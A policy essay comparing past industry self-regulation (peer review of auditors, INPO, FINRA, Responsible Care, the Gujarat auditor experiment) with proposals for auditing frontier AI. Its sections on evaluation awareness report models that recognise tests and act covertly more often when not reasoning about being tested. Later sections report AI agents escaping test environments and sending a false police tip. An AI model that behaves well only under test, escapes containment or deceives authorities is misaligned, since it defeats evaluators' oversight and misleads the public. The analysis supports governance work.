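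The Chemical Manufacturers Association introduced such a code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The code contained more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and transport. It required companies to keep reducing their pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but a decade later it had not expelled anyone. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, because it limits how far competitors can punish one another.

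Outsiders could check the results because federal law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used these reports to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's releases with those expected from a facility of its size in the same line of business. Responsible Care had only 130 members in the sample in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

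Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly relative to their peers than other firms did. Toxicity-weighted releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after the code began, but only among firms outside the programme.

King and Lenox suspect that some members answered critics by pointing to the code instead of making expensive changes. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their releases more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. The difference between members and other firms was no longer statistically significant when the study controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

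The companies that joined may also have been those that found pollution hardest to reduce, which would make a useful programme look ineffective. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That would make it cheaper for the company as a whole to join Responsible Care, but would not directly change what Dow did at a plant in Louisiana.

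The published version of this study (2013), which covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year during this period. An earlier draft with a smaller sample found no average effect on pollution intensity, but some of its calculations for air pollution showed increases of 7% to 9%. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution.

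The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A simpler method that matched members with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100.

Companies may have mainly followed the parts of the code that already served their interests, which would explain the difference between the two results. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from toxic releases falls on other people. But the benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. Either the programme helped most in its early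 years, or other companies caught up. Bowsher described a similar pattern in accounting, where the first peer reviews brought the clearest improvements.

The chemical association also tried peer review in 1996, but the reviewers did not audit companies or identify regulatory violations. In 1992, campaigners had telephoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about their environmental and safety policies, which the code required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, after peer review had begun, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

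In June 2002 the association decided to require outside certification of its members. Members had to start seeking certification in 2005, obtain it by the end of 2007, and renew it every three years. The industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by citing its new management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

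Certification had no measurable effect on average. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification was introduced. They found no discernible effect on emissions across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

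These studies could have missed a small benefit, but they suggest that outside certification alone does not fix a weak code. One likely reason is that the certifiers examined management practices, and a plant can have good procedures without reducing its pollution. The accountants' peer reviewers had a similar problem, because their standards were so broad that firms with weak practices could pass.

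### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution for the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement over two years. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups and left 240 under the old system. For the other 233 they made several changes together:

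- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians revisited some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Reports under the old system were mostly worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. In response, the factories cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

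Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from their incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it does not show which of them worked. Random assignment kept auditors from winning more work by pleasing a factory. The central fund kept factories from using the fee as leverage, and the repeat visits made it risky to invent a reading. The repeat visits might have achieved most of the improvement alone, or they might have failed if factories had still chosen their auditors. Finding out would have required separate groups of factories that each received only one change.

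American self-regulatory bodies have used some of these measures separately, with disappointing results. Audit firms funded the Public Oversight Board through pooled dues but chose their own peer reviewers. Government inspectors rechecked the Joint Commission's work, but hospitals chose and paid the Commission. These cases give some reason to use the measures together, though they are not controlled comparisons.

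Two features of Gujarat made honest auditing easier. A second technician could repeat a smoke measurement within weeks and compare the two numbers. It is much harder to repeat an auditor's judgment that a company's managers take risks seriously. The state regulator could also penalise a factory for a bad reading, so an accurate audit gave the factory a reason to clean up.

### The cases compared

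The table lists the main features of the older bodies and the AI arrangements. It also includes the government testing units for comparison, although they are not self-regulatory.

| Body | Who pays | Who appoints the overseers | Access | Publication | Penalties | Who prevailed in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants' peer review, 1977–2002 | Audit firms, through dues | The Public Oversight Board chose its own members, from a nominating committee's slate after 2001 | A sample of files, without audits in litigation | Grades in a public file | Closer supervision; expulsion was rare | The firms stalled the Board's reviews; the SEC bypassed the Board in 2002 |
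| INPO | Utilities | Utilities elect the board | About two weeks inside the plant | None to the public | Peer pressure and insurance costs | Philadelphia Electric resisted until the NRC shut Peach Bottom |
| FINRA and its predecessor, the NASD | Brokerage firms, through fees | At FINRA, firms elect some governors and the board appoints the public ones | Members must hand over records | Brokers' disciplinary histories | Fines, bars and expulsion | The SEC forced the NASD to reform in 1996 |
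| Joint Commission | Hospitals, through fees | Hospital, medical and dental associations chose most of the board in 2004 | Inspections, with notice to hospitals in 2004 | CMS reports accreditors' miss rates to Congress | Loss of accreditation, seldom used | The Commission, until Congress changed the law in 2008 |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The trade association | Chemical executives sat on the board | Self-assessment, then peer visits from 1996 | Self-assessments went to the association | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | No known case |
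| Planned AI standards authority | Mostly the industry | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | None reported | Not yet open |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | No common fund | No outside board | Whatever OpenAI agrees to | Partial; OpenAI can have confidential material removed | None | OpenAI narrowed METR's proposed study |
| American and British government testers | Taxpayers | Governments | Developers volunteer their models | The American unit stopped in June 2026 | None of their own | The White House |

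The winner of a dispute usually controlled something the other side needed. Audit firms held the documents the Public Oversight Board wanted, the NRC could keep Peach Bottom closed, and OpenAI has the models its assessors want to study. No body in the table won a dispute just because its charter made it independent.

How strict these bodies were depended less on who funded them than on whether members could stop paying or take their business elsewhere. Members pay for FINRA, INPO and the Joint Commission, just as they paid for the Public Oversight Board. Audit firms and hospitals could withdraw in one of these ways, but brokerage firms cannot.

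Having more outsiders on a board also made less difference than one might expect. All five members of the Public Oversight Board represented the public, but they could not obtain the documents they needed. INPO has no comparable board and probably did better. Overseers who can only advise are also easy to ignore or dismiss. Responsible Care had a Public Advisory Panel, but according to *Environmental Ethics*, a critic's website, the industry abolished it in 2000 and its short-lived successor in 2006.

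Insiders did the most obvious damage when they decided individual cases, as dealers did on the NASD's local committees. A body may need industry experts to write sensible rules, but it doesn't have to let them vote on whether to punish a rival or a friend.

A severe penalty has little effect if the body is unwilling to impose it. The Joint Commission rarely denied accreditation, since a hospital that lost it could also lose its Medicare income. Smaller penalties are easier to use, and the accountants' committee relied on them far more than on expulsion. But a full range of penalties does not guarantee that a body will use them on the right people. FINRA has such a range, and brokers with records of misconduct still find new jobs in the industry.

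Publicity has sometimes changed behaviour without any formal penalty, as it did when Nasdaq dealers were found to be avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar. Anyone could check the quotes, and lawyers were ready to sue. Rivals may also be willing to criticise each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but they have less reason to expose a fault they share.

### How INPO could be strict in secret

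INPO appears to have improved safety without ever publishing a plant's rating. But other utilities' chief executives, the industry's insurer and the NRC's inspectors all saw some of its findings, and all three had a reason to respond to bad news and some means of doing so. INPO could also go directly to the NRC, and King and Lenox report that it twice chose to show the agency its assessment of a plant.

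The chemical association relied on much the same peer pressure in its Responsible Care program. It held thousands of meetings a year and considered embarrassing a company in front of other chief executives its most effective method. But it had no inspectors of its own, and its members competed with one another in a much larger industry. It also had no regulator behind it like the NRC, which the political scientist Joseph Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Peer pressure may help when members depend on one another and a regulator can act, but the chemical industry's pollution record gives little reason to rely on it alone.

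A body can therefore be strict without publishing, but it will have trouble proving that it is. If INPO became more lenient, the public might learn of it only after an accident.

A body's strictness matters more when outsiders rely on its approval. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) shows that a private body's investigations can displace the penalties that a bad reputation would otherwise bring, leaving clients worse off. Customers who trust a certificate may stop asking awkward questions, so a certificate that means little can leave them less safe than having none.

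### Protection from members and from the regulator

A body is better protected from its members when they cannot withhold money, choose their own inspector or refuse to hand over documents. Repeat inspections also help, because they reveal leniency that the body would not report itself. Most of these protections work best with statutory backing, since a firm can leave a voluntary scheme when the inspections become uncomfortable.

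Protecting the body from the regulator requires different rules. Overseers need fixed terms, and officials should be able to remove them only for serious misconduct. The body needs an income that no official has to approve each year and a right to publish without showing the government a draft. It also helps if the body publishes written criteria before a dispute begins, because an official who wants a different result then has to argue against those criteria.

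Some measures strengthen a body against its members but make it more dependent on the government. Examples are FINRA's statutory powers, the SEC's appointments to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and the licences that California may require of AI auditors. A private inspector's findings have more force if they are shared with the regulator, but firms may then tell the inspector less.

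A body can gain more government power without becoming answerable to the public. Hester Peirce, in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, argues that FINRA no longer answers to its industry as a true self-regulatory body would, but also lacks the public accountability of a government agency. FINRA's members might welcome more control over it, and investors might prefer to see more of the SEC's findings about it. A body that answers to neither its industry nor the public can be left with nobody able to correct it.

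The trade-off is weakest for measures that work automatically. If a body assigns auditors by lot, neither a developer nor an official can pick a friendly one. If a formula in law sets the fee, either side will find it hard to withhold. If every report must be published on a fixed date, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details, nobody gets to decide whether a finding is too embarrassing to release. The Gujarat experiment provides some evidence for assignment by lot and fixed fees, at least when combined with repeat checks. No comparable experiment has tested fixed publication dates or protection from a regulator.

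Automatic rules have limits. A lottery needs several competent auditors to choose from, and a legislature can repeal any formula. In 2025, for example, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB. Automatic rules also do not give a body access to a firm's files. To get access, the body needs a legal right to it or a sanction the firm could not withstand, such as the loss of its insurance or its largest customers.

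## What does not carry over to frontier AI

Accountants, plant operators and hospitals mostly had familiar products and established ways of inspecting them. Frontier AI has a few competing developers, models that may recognise when they are being tested, and products that change within weeks. Each of these differences weakens a particular lesson from the older industries, some much more than others.

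### A handful of rivals

FINRA has more than 3,000 members. Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that an AI equivalent would have perhaps a dozen, each with outsized political influence. Thomas, then a Harvard law student, favours a version of FINRA for AI with a government agency above it.

The Big Five audit firms are therefore a closer precedent than the brokers. There is almost no evidence on whether they graded one another honestly, and a harsh reviewer in such a small group has reason to fear retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic criticised each other's models in 2025 without visible retaliation, but neither could have stopped the other's launch. If a developer blocked a competitor's release shortly before releasing its own model, the competitor would have a much stronger motive to retaliate.

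Rivals might also protect one another. Dozens of Nasdaq dealers kept prices up by convention alone, and four or five developers would find it easier to coordinate. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed.

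Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a secret pact. But *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that existing law gives developers only partial protection if they do agree on a slower pace.

A departure would also do more damage than in the older industries. Losing one typical broker would barely affect FINRA. If five developers shared the cost of a voluntary authority equally and one left, the authority would lose a fifth of its income, and perhaps its access to the most capable model. Each large member would therefore have something close to a veto over rules it disliked, even if the charter gave it none.

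*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes reducing this leverage by charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would protect the evaluation body's income but not its access, which only a law could secure.

Having few developers also brings advantages. Thomas points out that Bernie Madoff could hide an enormous fraud among thousands of broker-dealers, whereas the public and an agency could watch a dozen developers closely. He also expects developers to want their rivals checked, because each rule burdens some of them more than others. This is a good reply when only one company has a fault, but if all of them share it, someone outside the industry has to watch for it, and the developers' private plan has no agency to do that.

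### Tests that a model can recognise

Nuclear inspectors could assume that a pump worked the same way during a visit as after it. Many AI models can detect when somebody is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness, so an evaluator cannot assume that a model will behave the same way after the test.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built *EvalDetectBench* from transcripts of current safety tests and of ordinary use. Their benchmark measures how reliably a model can tell the two apart and how easy each test is to recognise. They report that frontier models can often recognise an evaluation.

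*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models by training a simple statistical classifier on each model's internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The best score for every model was above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All six models therefore represented the two kinds of prompt differently, but this does not show that they used the difference to decide how to behave.

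*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that gives more direct evidence of this. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, including whether it was in a test, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being tested. A model that recognises a test can therefore look safer than it will be in use.

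At least one outside evaluator has declined to say whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

The case for repeat inspections, which exposed lax hospital accreditors and helped to keep pollution auditors honest in Gujarat, is weaker for AI models because they may recognise a test and behave differently. A second technician could catch a false smoke reading because measuring the smoke did not change it. But two evaluators who give a model the same recognisable test can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Testing without notice does not help either, since the model may recognise the test from its questions.

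There is strong evidence that models can detect tests, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated this finding on 37 open models from seven families. How much detection changes behaviour is less settled. The same study warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Test detection mainly affects reassuring results, because a model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test.

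One reply is to inspect the company as well as the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine a developer's security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Some of these facts, such as whether a company skipped a promised review, do not depend on how its model behaves in a test.

They propose four levels of assurance:

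- The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- The second gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- The upper two are not yet feasible. At the very top, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Several of these authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits. They have little reason to understate what auditors can do, which makes their admission about the upper levels more believable. An honest certificate would have to include its level, which for now would be low. A standards authority could also use a benchmark like EvalDetectBench to find and replace the tests that models recognise most easily.

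### Weeks between models

Peer reviewers visited an audit firm every three years, and FINRA examines a broker at least once every four years. David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI's safety team, measures the time between generations of models in weeks. A developer that launched a model every eight weeks would release about 19 between three-year reviews. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them.

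Faster pre-release reviews would still miss models that developers use only internally. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, about 95% of the roughly 1,200 AI agents that escaped their test environment were running an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight. Thomas would require internal models to pass safety tests too. The body would then have to decide when a model that changes throughout its training counts as a new one.

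FINRA's legal procedures are also slow by this standard, since a major rule revision often takes a few months. A Cato Institute essay on FINRA argues that the delay is hard to avoid, because the more a private body can force companies to do, the more government supervision and appeals the Constitution requires, which slows the body down.

The essay finds the same drift in the history of broking. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. In 1975, Congress gave the SEC much more direct control.

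A Cato Institute essay proposes dividing the work among private bodies that each specialise in one risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and update their tests continuously. Each body would work under an agency that already has expertise in the field, and only the government could block a model or impose a penalty. The essay acknowledges that developers might look for the most lenient body, so it recommends a common minimum standard for all the bodies.

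Some aspects of a developer change slowly enough for traditional periodic inspections. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture periodically, reviewing the company again after a new release or a serious incident, and monitoring the rest automatically. Findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held. INPO already combines plant visits with indicators that it tracks between visits.

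Automatic monitoring is the least proven part of this plan, judging by the errors one investigator found in AI agents' analysis of the Hugging Face break-in.

### Whether developers share a fate

INPO could be strict partly because every utility feared the effects of another's accident. The reaction to the AI incidents of 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether developers have the same reason to police one another.

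Officials did extend some of the consequences to other companies. The FTC's investigation covers Anthropic and other companies as well as OpenAI, and six companies signed the White House accord. After the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, OpenAI limited the release of its own next model. But Anthropic's agents had also got into outside systems, so the FTC may be investigating Anthropic for its own conduct rather than OpenAI's.

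Investors seemed untroubled. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* describes a cheerful Tech Week in San Francisco in October, where speakers expected the government's hands-off approach to raise profits in AI defence and security. That same week, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House demanded full transparency from Anthropic but not from its competitors.

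Competition also makes the comparison with nuclear power doubtful. A household near Three Mile Island could not easily switch electricity companies, but a customer who loses faith in OpenAI can move to Anthropic the same day. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects a severe AI accident to damage the whole industry's reputation, but concedes that no such accident has happened yet.

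Even if Trout is right, a careless developer could keep the profit from an early release while its competitors shared the damage. Good intentions would not fully solve this, because the more developers decide alone whether a powerful system is safe, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge.

Companies that share a fate can also want to keep each other's problems quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed the two to settle, and they did.

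### Insurance as a source of discipline

Insurance could give developers the common interest they may lack. The nuclear utilities insure one another through a company they own, which accepts only INPO members. Trout wants a law that would push the major AI developers into a similar arrangement for catastrophic risks.

The nuclear record only partly supports this idea. Commercial insurers already covered operators' liability to the public before Three Mile Island, but that did not prevent the accident. From 1975, federal law also required every operator to contribute to the cost of another's major accident, but only after it happened. The prospect of that payment was not enough to make operators inspect one another. They created their own insurer and INPO only after the accident frightened them. Insurance can even make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage.

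The AI insurance market was still small in late 2025. Start-ups and established insurers such as Chubb and Munich Re offered policies, but these covered only small and medium-sized accidents involving AI products. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. Thomas points out that the pool of American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft.

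Cyber insurance may be a better guide to what AI insurers could achieve soon. After decades of failure, cyber insurers made their customers safer, mostly by requiring familiar precautions such as prompt software updates and a second login step. AI insurers might likewise stop the most careless uses of a model, but they would find it much harder to price a disaster that has never happened.

Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research. Even so, Trout does not expect insurers that could discipline frontier developers to emerge unless the law requires it.

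### Models beyond the body's reach

The NRC can close any commercial reactor in the United States, and FINRA can bar a broker from the American market. No American body has comparable power over an AI model trained in China. Hassabis wants his standards to apply to frontier models from every country, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he does not explain how Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu would be made to comply. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that broad access to AI makes it more secure, which is nearly the opposite of Hassabis's approach.

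China's government may also see a safety body as a way to hold Chinese companies back. When American developers called for a slowdown, the state newspaper *China Daily* replied that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit for agreeing to slow AI development*). Amodei had made this suspicion more plausible by writing that he wanted to widen America's lead.

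Open-weight models are even harder to control, because their developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Thomas would regulate the American companies that offer such models to others. A cloud provider could not host a foreign closed model without certification, and businesses could use only open-weight models from an approved register. He accepts that a determined individual would get around these rules, but believes that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. His argument works better for accidents than for attacks, because an attacker would ignore the register. His proposal also needs a law, so developers could not carry it out through their private authority.

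Governments might have more success monitoring the training of models than tracking finished ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an AI counterpart to the UN's nuclear inspectors, points out that a trained model is intangible software but that training one takes extremely expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a copied file, but monitoring data centres would not control models already in circulation.

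Secrecy would limit who can inspect. Some tests of cyber and biological capabilities require a security clearance, which foreign nationals cannot get. Thomas gives this as one reason to keep foreign companies out of the body's membership while still requiring them to follow its rules. Those companies and their governments would then have to trust results they could not check.

The evaluators' ties to developers differ less from past cases. Former partners of the big audit firms sat on the accountants' Public Oversight Board, and AI safety is a younger field with fewer experts to choose from. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, told the Associated Press that a company's internal evaluators and the outside evaluators it hires are both vulnerable to undue pressure.

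Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Without disclosure, outsiders cannot tell how many evaluators share funders or investors with the companies they assess. Financial ties do not always stop investors from reporting problems. Amazon's chief executive told the White House about the flaw in Fable 5 even though Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic.

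### Waiting for a disaster

Utilities founded INPO after Three Mile Island, and Congress replaced the accountants' peer reviews of public-company auditors after Enron and WorldCom. In both cases the damage was serious, but the country recovered and could apply what it had learned. Thomas argues that this may not be possible with frontier AI. If the developers' warnings are right, some harms would be irreversible and no court could compensate the victims, so somebody has to intervene before the first such harm occurs.

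People disagree sharply about how likely such harms are, and President Trump has dismissed the warnings as a hoax. But the argument also holds for harms short of human extinction. An engineered disease that killed millions would be an unacceptable way to learn that an evaluator had been too lenient.

The best reply is that an industry can learn from smaller failures. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own organisation, argues in an issue brief that voluntary channels are generally better than compulsory ones for sharing lower-risk incidents and early warnings. It fears a very broad reporting law would discourage companies from volunteering them. Developers have an interest in keeping such laws narrow, but INPO's reports on mishaps show that voluntary sharing can work when a regulator separately requires companies to report serious cases.

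An industry can also fail to act on a warning, as nuclear operators did after a valve stuck at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island. AI companies and governments have reacted faster. Within five months of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had let in outside assessors, six companies had agreed to dates for hiring auditors, and California and Australia had announced plans for compulsory evaluation. So far these are limited trials, promises and proposals. Small incidents are also a poor guide to dangers that don't first appear in a milder form. For example, a model that behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test might give little warning before it did serious damage.

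### What does carry over

The lessons about how companies behave carry over better than the lessons about inspecting products. An AI developer still has managers who want a good report, employees who know about problems, and records that it would prefer to keep private. Who chooses the inspector and whether the company can withhold money or documents matter as much here as in accounting, even without a reliable test of a model's behaviour.

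Industry groups can also do useful work without legal powers. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary safety programmes can make good use of AI companies' expertise and resources, but they address some of their recommendations to national regulators. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, likewise gives self-regulatory bodies a narrow role alongside public oversight.

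INPO's system for circulating reports of mishaps may be the easiest thing to copy. Developers could warn one another that an agent had escaped its test environment even if they hadn't agreed on what makes a model safe. The warning would be useful even if they disagreed about why the agent escaped.

The hospital inspections also show the value of overseeing the inspectors. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB to supervise AI auditors. It could withdraw auditors' accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could examine auditors' working methods and independence even while the science of testing models remained unsettled.

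The American electricity industry's self-regulatory body for grid reliability has a committee of technical experts who can take emerging risks straight to its board. Thomas would create a similar committee of safety officers from the AI developers. The self-regulatory body could license each officer, who would be personally accountable for signing off on their company's safety tests. An officer who refused to sign would have professional standing outside the company and could take the licence to another employer.
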